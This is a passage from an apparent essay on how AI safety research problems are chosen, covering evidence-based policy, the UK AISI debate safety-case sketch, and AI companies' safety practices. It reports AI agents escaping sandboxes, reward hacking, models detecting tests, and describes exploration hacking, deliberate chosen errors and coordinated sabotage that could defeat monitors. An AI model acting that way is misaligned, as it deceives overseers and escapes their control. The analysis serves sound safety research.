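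Applied to AI safety, this suggests that a legislature listing research problems today would probably choose the wrong ones. The AI company Anthropic made a similar case in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), warning that it is easy for researchers who reason without experiments to fix on problems that never arise "or to miss large problems that do". Anthropic expected that ways of detecting and correcting safety failures would be very hard to plan in advance, and described its research plans as short-term bets. It also expected some problems to appear only once models could understand their situation and deceive people. Some models now behave differently when they detect a test, which seems to be an early example.

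Anthropic was also unsure how difficult the whole problem is, so it spread its research over three possibilities:

| Scenario | What it would mean | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses and help policymakers with misuse and social disruption |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Find dangers and develop safe ways to train powerful models |
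| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Gather evidence of this and warn the world to stop |

The portfolio combines better techniques for making systems safe with better ways of finding out how safe they are. Anthropic expected the latter to be useful in every scenario, because people would need evidence that a system was safe in the first scenario and that safety was unattainable in the third. A law that required developers to measure danger would fit all three scenarios, while one that prescribed a single technique might be irrelevant in two of them. In the same document, Anthropic announced that it planned to develop models beyond a certain capability only if they could meet safety standards, so the company evidently thought it could adopt a requirement without settling its research plan.

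Polanyi's argument doesn't cover much of AI safety research, because he explicitly set aside work done in industrial and government laboratories. He also allowed that scientists willingly turn to tasks of public interest in emergencies, and some people would describe the present situation as an emergency. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, thinks that Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science deserve attention, but that his main conclusions should be more moderate.

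Polanyi's jigsaw analogy also depends on the helpers being able to see the puzzle. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish research that makes models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up that progress. This is a respectable reason for secrecy, and commercial competition gives companies another. But outside researchers can't adjust their work to results they haven't seen. Someone who accepts Polanyi's account of how science succeeds therefore has a reason to support rules requiring AI companies to disclose more.

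### Waiting for evidence

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar caution to legislation. Seventeen academics published it that September, during the argument over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill soon afterwards. The paper argues that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence of risk, because a law that misunderstands the risk could do more harm than good. It gives the AI Act and Biden's order as examples of policy with weak foundations, since both set thresholds by the computing power used in training, with no solid evidence for the numbers.

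They want researchers to study marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner a recipe that any search engine could find, its marginal risk is small, and a rule that targets chatbots will achieve little. Their programme has four milestones: a classification of the risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint that matches policies to conditions. People who disagree about whether AI will soon make large cyberattacks easier could agree in advance on what governments should do if it does.

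In the meantime, the statement supports more transparency, monitoring for harm after release, and mechanisms to warn society early. Some politicians and investors have used the demand for evidence more bluntly. In his veto message, Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", and Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against new AI rules until people understand the marginal risks.

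One difficulty is deciding what counts as evidence. The Center for AI Policy points out that some disasters are predictable before they first happen. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harms. Under this definition, a legislature could act on a convincing test result without waiting for people to be harmed, but it would still have to decide how convincing the result was.

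### The reply that rules create evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that policy needs evidence but think that waiting for evidence makes it harder to get. Much of the evidence about AI comes from people with an interest in what it shows. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, which sometimes deceived and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and organisational decisions behind them. A report would have helped other researchers but brought Microsoft bad publicity.

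The companies also influence research done elsewhere. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found most academic computer scientists had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. They criticise Bommasani and colleagues on the same grounds, noting that five of the seventeen had industry affiliations that the statement didn't disclose. This is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that it is wrong.

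They compare the present debate with earlier ones over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which industries delayed regulation by insisting that the science was too uncertain. They also warn that a good record can mislead even honest engineers. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart, and those successes made it easier to disregard safety warnings.

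The central distinction in their reply is between process requirements and substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a duty to print nutritional information is a process requirement. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to hurry with process requirements, because these supply the missing knowledge and do much less harm if they turn out to be mistaken. For example, a government that set a registration threshold too low would mainly cause some companies unnecessary paperwork.

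They propose fifteen measures, none of which depends on a view about which risks are real. The last column gives their assessment of EU law in February 2025.

| Measure | What it involves | In EU law? |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance institutes | Governments study risks, evaluate systems and collect good practice | Yes |
| Registration | Developers register their most advanced systems, even unreleased ones | Yes |
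| Specification | Developers document intended uses, behaviour and basic facts such as scale | Yes |
| Internal risk assessment | Developers assess risks and report the results | Yes |
| Independent risk assessment | An outside body reports its access, methods and findings | Partly |
| Plans to reduce risk | Developers report the risks to society and their measures against them | Yes |
| Monitoring after release | Developers report regularly on uses and effects | Yes |
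| Security | Developers describe their protections without giving away sensitive details | Yes |
| Computing power | Developers document how much they use, who provides it and where it is | Partly |
| Shutdown | Developers document any procedures for shutting systems down | Partly |
| Access to documents | Authorities see everything and the public sees a redacted version | Partly |
| Comparison in court | Courts may compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers | No |
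| Labels | AI-generated content carries metadata, watermarks or notices | Partly |
| Whistleblowers | The law forbids retaliation and rewards people who report violations | Yes |
| Incident reports | Developers report substantial incidents promptly | Yes |

At that time Britain had only the first of these. The United States also had an institute, along with partial proposals on registration and computing power.

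Most of the measures require documents, so they seem open to the objection about paperwork. Casper and colleagues answer that outsiders must be able to read and use the documents. If a developer knows that a court may compare its risk assessment with a competitor's, it has a reason to do the assessment properly. Without a duty to document risks, companies have a reason to record less. Lawyers advise them to be careful about recording dangers, because an engineer's email about a design fault may later help the other side in a lawsuit. As a result, a company may know less about its own product than it could.

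Casper and colleagues also consider two objections to the list. The first is that the measures are burdensome. They reply that the largest developers have already promised to do the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments, though this reply is weaker for smaller companies that have promised nothing. The second objection is that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. They think this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, in which case the public would be better off having it.

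Their case is convincing for facts that a developer already has, such as an incident or the size of a training run. It is weaker for risks that are hard to measure. A law can make a company assess whether its model would resist human control, but if no good test exists, the assessment may contain little information and still reassure people. For those risks, compulsory reports would have to be combined with research on better tests, the kind of work that Reuel and colleagues wanted machine-learning researchers to do.

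The two sides disagree less in practice than their papers' titles suggest. Members of Bommasani's group have since recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices to the public, so both camps can support compulsory disclosure now. They still differ on how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what a developer may build or sell.

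### Problems that researchers leave alone

Discovery-led research has a weakness that follows from Polanyi's own account of how scientists choose problems. He thought a scientist should pick a problem that is neither too hard nor too easy, since either would waste the scientist's abilities, and he called this the line "of greatest excitement". This is sensible in pure science, where a problem that is too hard today can wait for a better idea, but in AI safety a company may release a dangerous system before any researcher finds the relevant problem attractive.

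Polanyi knew of this worry and thought that central planners couldn't do better. In 1945 the physicist Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, asked the Royal Society to help correct an imbalance in British science, because he feared that universities were following fashion when they filled posts and neglecting more important subjects. Committees of eminent scientists listed the neglected subjects. Polanyi served on the chemistry committee and found its list vague and trivial, and Darwin himself called the reports "rather disappointing". The Society sent universities seven recommendations for new schools of research. Nobody at Manchester, where Polanyi was a professor of chemistry, told him about the one that concerned his field.

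He took this as proof that a central authority can't improve on scientists' own choices. The episode seems a poor test of that claim, because the Society had no power over the universities and offered them no money to follow its advice. He proposed instead to support subjects that were already attracting distinguished people, which would do nothing for an important problem that had not attracted any.

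The available figures suggest that AI researchers favour certain kinds of work. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Abeba Birhane and colleagues of the values expressed in 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019. Values connected with performance appeared far more often than user rights and ethical principles. Researchers also appear to favour problems that are easy to measure. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly hostile remarks about a group, since anyone can spot such remarks, but the same models still associate different groups with different words and ideas, which is harder to detect and correct.

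Benchmarks can make this worse by directing effort towards whatever they score. Richard Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that many benchmarks meant to measure whether models are harmless mostly reflected the models' general ability. A team could therefore improve its safety score by training a more capable model, without doing any safety research.

These findings are indirect evidence about AI safety. Birhane's sample covers machine learning in general and ends before ChatGPT, and none of the figures shows how safety researchers divide their time between topics. Even a recent count of papers would not be enough to identify neglected topics, since a topic with few papers may be unimportant or may need only a few. Someone would have to rank the topics by importance, independently of how many people work on them, as Darwin's committees tried to do. The British institute's approach is to derive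 the list from the gaps in incomplete safety cases.

Commercial value also affects which problems look attractive. Anthropic defends reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, as real safety research, and says that later safety methods depended on it. The method also made chatbots much more useful to customers. A company with no interest in safety would still have had good reason to develop it, but would not have had good reason to do research that might show its best model to be too dangerous to sell.

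Requirements don't necessarily correct this bias. Officials who enforce rules will prefer ones that inspectors can check, so they will tend towards the same measurable problems that researchers already favour. A developer might then have scientific and legal reasons to work on openly hostile remarks, but no such reasons to work on the subtler associations.

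## Working backwards from a safety argument

Researchers can also choose their problems by writing out the argument that would show a future AI system to be safe, and working on the steps they cannot yet support. They still have a requirement to meet, because the argument has to hold, but they write the argument themselves and revise it as they learn more. The most developed example comes from the alignment team at UK AISI, which works to prevent AI systems from pursuing harmful courses of action outside human control. The team published its research agenda in May 2025.

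The team starts from a coordination problem. The value of a piece of alignment research often depends on other people's work. A new training method is of little use until someone finds an efficient way to run it, and researchers need a theory before they can apply the results of an experiment on today's models to more capable ones. These connections are hard to see, so researchers tend to pick problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test and neglect others that the whole effort needs. Polanyi's account of how scientists choose problems would predict the same bias.

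The team's remedy is the safety case sketch. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already recommended full safety cases to developers. A sketch has the same form, but researchers write it before there is a system to defend, so they lose nothing by pointing out its gaps.

### Debate as a training game

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work through one such argument in detail. They imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman AI agent to do research, including on safety. The agent might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results, and the staff might be unable to tell. The agent is also hard to train with human feedback, because people who can't recognise a bad answer will reward whatever convinces them.

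Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses a second AI system to find faults in the first one's answers. Two models argue about an answer, a judge decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. This is meant to make lying a losing strategy, because an equally capable opponent can point out a lie that the judge would have missed alone.

A complete debate on a hard question would be far too long to judge, so the debaters follow a single line of argument. Suppose one of them, Alice, claims that a filter removes 99% of the dangerous documents from a training set. She supports this with smaller claims, such as that the test sample was random and that people labelled it correctly. Her opponent, Bob, gives each smaller claim a probability. If Alice thinks one of his probabilities is wrong, the debate can move to that claim. She then breaks it down further, until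 the remaining question is simple enough for a person, or a model that imitates one, to settle. Buhl and colleagues compare this to a game of Go, which covers only a tiny part of what could have happened but is still evidence of who plays better.

After training, the company would run the agent in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff would send in a question, and the agent would spend perhaps 12 hours on work that takes people a week or two. It would send back something like a research paper, and staff would then reset the data centre.

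### Four claims and the problems they leave

To show that this arrangement is safe, the developer would have to defend four claims. One is that the agent has learned to play the debate game well. More precisely, training must have reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do noticeably better with any other strategy. Developers can see when training has stopped producing improvements, but this may only mean that the models have settled into mediocre play.

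Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. Nobody yet knows how to get a robust "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards in this way. One suggestion is to freeze Alice and continue training Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, it was probably not exploration hacking. Another is to train some models to hold back deliberately, and then see which methods prevent it. The problem is at least fairly well defined, since rewards are numbers, whereas researchers struggle to define "scheming".

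The developer must also show that the game rewards correct answers. Since people can't check the agent's answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary computation, too large to run in practice, that would explore every possible argument and counterargument and put each one to a judge. The developer would have to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as this computation, and argue that the computation's answers would mostly be true.

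Earlier debate experiments with people exposed an obstacle to this, called the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater presents a long, flawed argument, and neither side can find the flaw in a reasonable time. Under older rules, a debater lost if they could not point to the mistake. Under the newer rules, Bob only has to estimate probabilities. As a simplified example, suppose an argument has 100 independent steps and Bob considers each step 99% likely to be right. He cannot say which step is wrong, but the chance that all are right is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, so he can still reject the conclusion.

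The same arithmetic shows the weakness of the newer rules. If Bob had put each step at 99.9%, the conclusion would have a probability of about 90%, so the result depends on a difference that hardly anyone could judge reliably. The method therefore assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the answer. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence for this assumption and left that part of their diagram blank. If a question is unstable, the method returns no answer, which is safe but unhelpful. The research problem is to relax the assumption or find a way to make unstable questions stable.

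Judges have to be reliable too. Random mistakes should cancel out over many rounds of training, but the agent could learn to exploit a systematic bias. Nobody knows where all the biases lie, so the team proposes to assume that people are wrong about a small, unknown fraction of questions. It would then design a debate that reports uncertainty whenever mistakes on those questions could reverse the answer.

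The evidence that debate works at all is limited. In some experiments it made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but it has not shown the same benefit in experiments where that advantage was small or absent. Most of the experiments used short debates and a single set of reading-comprehension questions, so they provide little evidence about how debate would work in a dispute over two weeks of technical research.

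Another claim is that the agent will remain honest after the company deploys it. Buhl and colleagues would keep debating every answer and action, and retrain the agent frequently. This is fairly convincing if the company can tolerate a few mistakes between training rounds. It fails when a single mistake could be disastrous, because retraining would come too late. One idea for such cases is to generate many candidate actions and use debate to choose between them before the agent acts.

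The last claim is that being right most of the time is enough. Suppose that effective sabotage takes at least ten bad actions in one run, that a run has 2,000 actions, and that the agent errs on at most one action in 1,000. An average run would then contain at most two errors, and if errors were independent, at most about one run in 20,000 would contain ten or more. These numbers are invented. Finding real ones is a research problem that starts with defining an "action". The agent might also do harm without an outright error, by choosing the acceptable answer that best serves a hidden aim. The team wants a method, which it calls "unexploitable search", that would make the agent choose at random among acceptable answers instead.

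### Between testing and proof

The team calls this kind of argument an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a process will meet some specification given enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and accurate human judgements. The developer also needs evidence that the real process comes close to the ideal one, which the exploration guarantee is meant to provide.

The team chose this approach because it thinks tests on current models may be too weak to establish the safety of more capable ones, and full formal verification may be too hard. An asymptotic guarantee applies to training, so it doesn't need the world model that Guaranteed Safe AI requires. However, it allows some errors and relies on experiments to assess things such as the quality of human judgement.

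These guarantees usually specify a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is small, but the errors they allow may be the most dangerous ones. Standard learning theory treats errors as randomly scattered. Suppose a company asks its system 1,000 questions, including whether the next model is safe to release, and ε is 0.1%. A system that makes random errors has about one chance in 1,000 of getting that question wrong. A system that can choose its errors could always get that question wrong and answer the other 999 correctly, and its error rate would still be 0.1%.

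Deliberate errors also undermine the calculation about sabotage. Copies of the same agent in separate runs could all follow a rule such as "make mistakes only when the research is about monitoring", without exchanging a message. There could then be many errors in the few runs that mattered and none in most of the others. Buhl and colleagues say coordination between runs could defeat their argument, and resetting the data centre doesn't fully rule it out. They have some hope that the remaining errors would be minor, because people may be less likely to overlook serious ones, but they are far from confident about extending the argument to high-stakes uses.

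### Handing problems to other fields

A sketch divides a large question into pieces that people can work on without understanding the whole. For example, the team wants a way of finding "bad contexts", situations in which a model would answer differently from how it answers in training. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks then have a narrower task than explaining an entire network, and researchers working on debate can assume that the task will be solved and carry on. The team thinks that ten times as many theorists could work on alignment using only the problems already available. It wants to recruit people who have never worked on AI safety:

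| Doubt in the debate sketch | A separate problem | Suitable researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Does training find the best way to play? | Explain when training gets close to the best result, without the simplifying assumption of convexity, which neural networks violate | Learning theorists |
| Are the answers stable? | Adapt existing theorems about making unstable computations stable to arguments in ordinary language | Complexity theorists |
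| Are the judges reliable? | Design and test the procedure by which people settle the smallest claims | Cognitive scientists |
| Do obfuscated arguments occur in practice? | Build a dataset that would reveal them in debates between AI systems | Machine-learning researchers |

The Alignment Project, which the institute launched in July 2025, funds such work. It began with £15 million from a coalition that included the British government, Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, and it offered grants of up to £1 million as well as computing power. By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, total funding had reached £27 million, and 60 projects in eight countries had been awarded the first grants.

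Those projects had run for less than a year by late 2026, too short a time to judge whether outsiders can solve problems that specialists defined for them. In June 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published the newer debate rules, with a proof that an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent. The proof still assumes stability. The requirement had changed twice in seven years, first because experiments revealed obfuscated arguments and then because the remedy for them created a need for stability, so a law that specified the 2018 version of debate would have needed two amendments.

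### Objections to the method

Someone who started from a different safety method would end up with a different list of problems, as a reader who commented on the agenda pointed out. One could ask, for example, what would make learning from human feedback work, or what would make an AI system that plans with an explicit model of the world safe. The reader didn't expect debate to succeed, but thought the debate sketch had led to research problems that would be useful more widely. A member of the team agreed that it was important for some of the ideas not to depend on debate, and added that writing the sketch had made exploration hacking look like a larger part of the problem than before.

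This exchange suggests that funders should treat a single sketch cautiously. Theorems about the fine details of one debate game would lose most of their value if debate failed. A way to stop models from holding back during training would help with almost any method that uses rewards. Comparing sketches that start from different methods would show which problems recur. The reader also doubted that researchers could define every term before solving the problem. If a model of human judgement is detailed enough, every mistake looks systematic, and defining "systematic human error" becomes as hard as aligning the AI system.

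A sketch may also depend on guesses. Buhl and colleagues describe their details as hypothetical and admit that their choice of exploration hacking as the main danger in training is mostly a hunch. They don't think anyone could make a strong safety argument from the sketch with current techniques. They develop the argument for only one of the three ways the agent might cause harm, research sabotage. They leave aside malicious code and escape from the data centre, assuming that the environment is secure enough and that similar arguments would apply.

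In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their sandboxes and attacked Hugging Face, which makes that assumption look less safe than it did in 2025. The comparison isn't exact, because the imagined data centre has no external connection, but OpenAI has since moved closer to that arrangement. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI writes that it now thinks frontier models should train without live internet access, and that it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A sketch that states its assumptions makes them easier to check against events like these, but researchers who take their agenda from it may still spend years on honesty when the sandbox is the weakest point.

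A more serious worry is that people writing a document to prove safety may start from that conclusion and collect support for it. This has happened in Britain's armed forces, whose definition of a safety case AISI borrowed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork.

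Supporters can answer that a good safety case includes the arguments against itself. Buhl and colleagues include "defeaters" in their diagram, which are claims that, if true, would make a piece of evidence insufficient. A developer would have to explain what it had done about each one. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call safety cases "defensible", which implies that someone will attack them. Public researchers who want grants for unsolved problems have good reason to list defeaters, but a company has much less once it has spent a lot of money on a model and needs approval to continue.

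### OpenAI's proposal for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI had just paused the training of its most capable models because an agent had slipped past its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

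The most detailed accounts of the guidelines are by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, and in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The main points are these:

| Area | What OpenAI wants in place |
|---|---|
| Training tasks | AI agents and people look for faults that a model could exploit to earn rewards it doesn't deserve. Staff track whether models recognise tests and set limits that would block a run |
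| Containment | Several layers of isolation, which staff repeatedly attack using versions of the models in training. Nobody can alter the records of what agents did |
| Monitoring | A live system catches known kinds of misbehaviour. Training stops automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time |
| Review | A colleague writes a dissent looking for holes in the safety case, and the training team responds. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run |
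| New problems | The company is ready to pause every affected run if it discovers something that could invalidate the safety case |
| Serious incidents | Researchers trace the cause, and the company publishes the findings |

Another OpenAI rule is that the automated graders that award rewards shouldn't see the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A model that lost marks for writing down a plan to cheat might learn to cheat without writing the plan down, and the monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

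Most of these are process requirements. Buhl and colleagues would have a developer show that training had made the agent honest, whereas OpenAI mostly asks for inspections, barriers and alarms around an agent that may not be honest. OpenAI's stated reason is that it doubts it can make safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star", as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity appears at each new level of ability. In November it added that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relied heavily on security and sandboxing during training. It also wrote that the Hugging Face attack had shown why sandboxing alone was not enough.

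The case therefore rests on combining protections that OpenAI considers insufficient on their own. If a monitor misses one dangerous act in 100, and a sandbox independently fails to contain one in 100, only one in 10,000 gets past both. But a model clever enough to find a hole in the sandbox may also be good at avoiding the monitor, and in the worst case the combined figure would be no better than one in 100. Because of the guidelines, researchers need to work out how often the protections fail together. OpenAI is already studying the related problem of how to measure whether a monitor can detect a model's mistakes and unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions.

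The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside the company or by customers. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but doubts that the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system. He worries about relying on lists of risks, presumably because a list includes only the risks its writers thought of. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, which would give researchers more failures to learn from.

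The dissents and vetoes partly address the problem of advocacy, although everyone who holds a veto works for the company. OpenAI has since brought in outsiders as well, signing agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine four claims about subversion, meaning models secretly working against their developers. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. The arrangement falls short of the employee-level access for evaluators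 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, later proposed extending the idea to the whole industry, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross an agreed capability threshold. At the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people could monitor the model. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without reaching the threshold that would oblige its developer to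 make a case. The proposal leaves open how the thresholds would be enforced and what role governments would have.

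## How AI companies choose their safety research

Most of the research in these plans would take place inside AI companies, where it competes for people and computing power with work on products and more capable models. Leaders make public promises, managers divide staff and computing power, and team leads pick most of the individual problems. Accidents and customers' needs can change those choices. Outsiders see little of this, so the documented cases come largely from the companies themselves.

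### Promises by leaders

OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment programme. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI. They planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and give it much of the remaining work. They set no measurable target, and would count the problem as solved only if they could convince other experts that it was.

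OpenAI also pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over the four years. The pledge was smaller than it sounded because the company was growing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that Anthropic's spending on computing doubled in about six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If a company's computing power grew that fast, it would be 16 times as large after two years, and a fifth of the original amount would be 1.25% of the new total.

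The programme ended after ten months, in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. People familiar with the team told reporters that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for processors and had never delivered the 20%. No law had required OpenAI to start the programme, and no outsider could make the company continue it.

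OpenAI's published priorities are now more closely tied to its current training runs. The company wants safety documentation before each large reinforcement learning run, which gives researchers specific problems to work on, such as measuring how often safeguards fail together. OpenAI wrote these conditions itself after its agents escaped. Its new monitoring tools should alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, according to Fortune (2026).

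### Dividing computers and staff

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in a sample week in July, and that the share was about 12% for research carried out by AI (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*). Anthropic called the figures conservative because it had counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

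The 6% is difficult to compare with OpenAI's 20%. It excludes the computers that serve customers, while OpenAI's pledge covered all the computing power the company had secured. It also covers a single week, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* gives as 13 to 20 July, and relies on labels that Gan describes as best-effort. Some safety research, such as proving a theorem about debate, also needs hardly any computing power.

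A company can reassign staff faster than it can build data centres. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some researchers left the training of new models to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. The transfer came before the summer's incidents, although the details became public after them, on 31 August.

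Anthropic gives three internal reasons for the transfer: its Mythos model had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using far more autonomous agents, and it was adding infrastructure faster than its defences could adapt. It doesn't cite a regulator's demand, but it does set goals for itself through the RSP and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. Many of these goals need several departments to work together.

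Managers can move 150 engineers in a few weeks, but only to work on dangers they have already noticed. Anthropic acknowledges that the effort also missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. In July the company reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems through a third-party test environment that somebody had mistakenly left connected to the internet.

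### What researchers find promising

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published its approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match skilled people at most mental tasks. The company distinguished four kinds of danger: misuse, misalignment (a system knowingly acting against its developers' intentions), honest mistakes, and harms from interactions among many people and systems. It concentrated on misuse and misalignment. It proposed to address misalignment with better oversight during training, including methods like debate, and with monitoring and access controls that would limit the damage if training failed. Because DeepMind thought AGI might arrive by 2030, it preferred methods it could quickly apply to the current way of building AI.

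A plan this broad leaves most choices to individual teams. In March 2025, for example, DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which had taken up much of its effort. The technique breaks down a network's internal activity into many components, and the team hoped that people could recognise what each one represents and eventually understand the whole network. The announcement came after the team tested the technique on a practical problem, detecting harmful requests, including requests unlike the examples it had trained on. A linear probe, a much simpler tool that looks for one pattern in the network's activity, did better.

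That December, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, and his colleagues explained a wider move to what they called pragmatic interpretability. They said that attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks had made disappointing progress, and that without a practical test researchers could easily believe they understood more than they did. The latest models also showed behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising that they were being tested. The team now prefers to start from a safety problem, find a task on which it can measure progress, and try the simplest method first. It still allows open-ended exploration for a limited time.

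Researchers made this change because their own experiments had disappointed them, and no rule required it. The result closely resembles requirement-led research, except that the team can replace the target whenever it stops being useful. It also resembles what Stokes admired in Pasteur. But a probe can find only the kinds of behaviour that someone has thought to look for. If a future model deceived people in an unfamiliar way, researchers might need the fuller understanding that the team had decided was too slow to pursue.

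### Products and accidents

Products can create demand for safety research. A business doesn't want an assistant that obeys instructions hidden in an email, so it will pay for a model that resists them. Anthropic's generally released models come with classifiers that block prohibited cyber activity, such as writing malware, in real time. A classifier that blocks too much annoys legitimate customers, so the company has a commercial reason to make it more accurate.

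The same commercial pressure also leads companies to reject some safety methods. Anthropic notes that safety training can make a model refuse more tasks, which makes it less useful. When its researchers tested ways of improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they rejected any that made it refuse more harmless requests. This is reasonable, since a model that refused everything would be safe but useless, but it also means that the company can reject a method that reduces a danger.

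Accidents inside a company can change research more abruptly. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a version of Mythos was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model was also piling up disclaimers to collect rewards meant for honesty. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. In April, it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them, and it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use as faulty.

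After the July incidents, Anthropic tested whether faulty training tasks could make a model behave worse. It trained a model on 80 real tasks that had rewarded cheating or could have done so. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked imaginary companies and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy an automated grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that faulty tasks can produce dangerous behaviour. It is weaker evidence that they caused the July incidents, and Anthropic claims only that they may have contributed.

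Outsiders influenced this work mainly by supplying information. OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped from a sandbox prompted Anthropic to check its own records, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident involving Mythos in August. Anthropic now requires any organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices such as having the model try to escape from the sandbox before the evaluation begins and confirming that the task can be solved. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator must work out whether they can reliably stop a model that exceeds its instructions, which is a research problem.

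### Where the computing power should come from

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks who should give up computing power if a company does more safety research. His model, in a paper dated November 2026, divides one company's computers among capability research (which makes models more powerful), safety research and customers. In the model, the chance of catastrophe per month is approximately

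(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e<sup>−*S*</sup>.

Here *h* is the danger of spending a month at the current level of capability, *k* is the danger of each step up, and *v* is the speed of progress. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves the danger from then on. Slowing capability research gives *S* more time to grow before each new level, but it also prolongs exposure to *h*.

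Half of the safety learning at the starting level needs no dedicated computing power in Gan's baseline, because a company learns something just from studying the models it has released. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If safety has a share *s* of the computers, knowledge grows at

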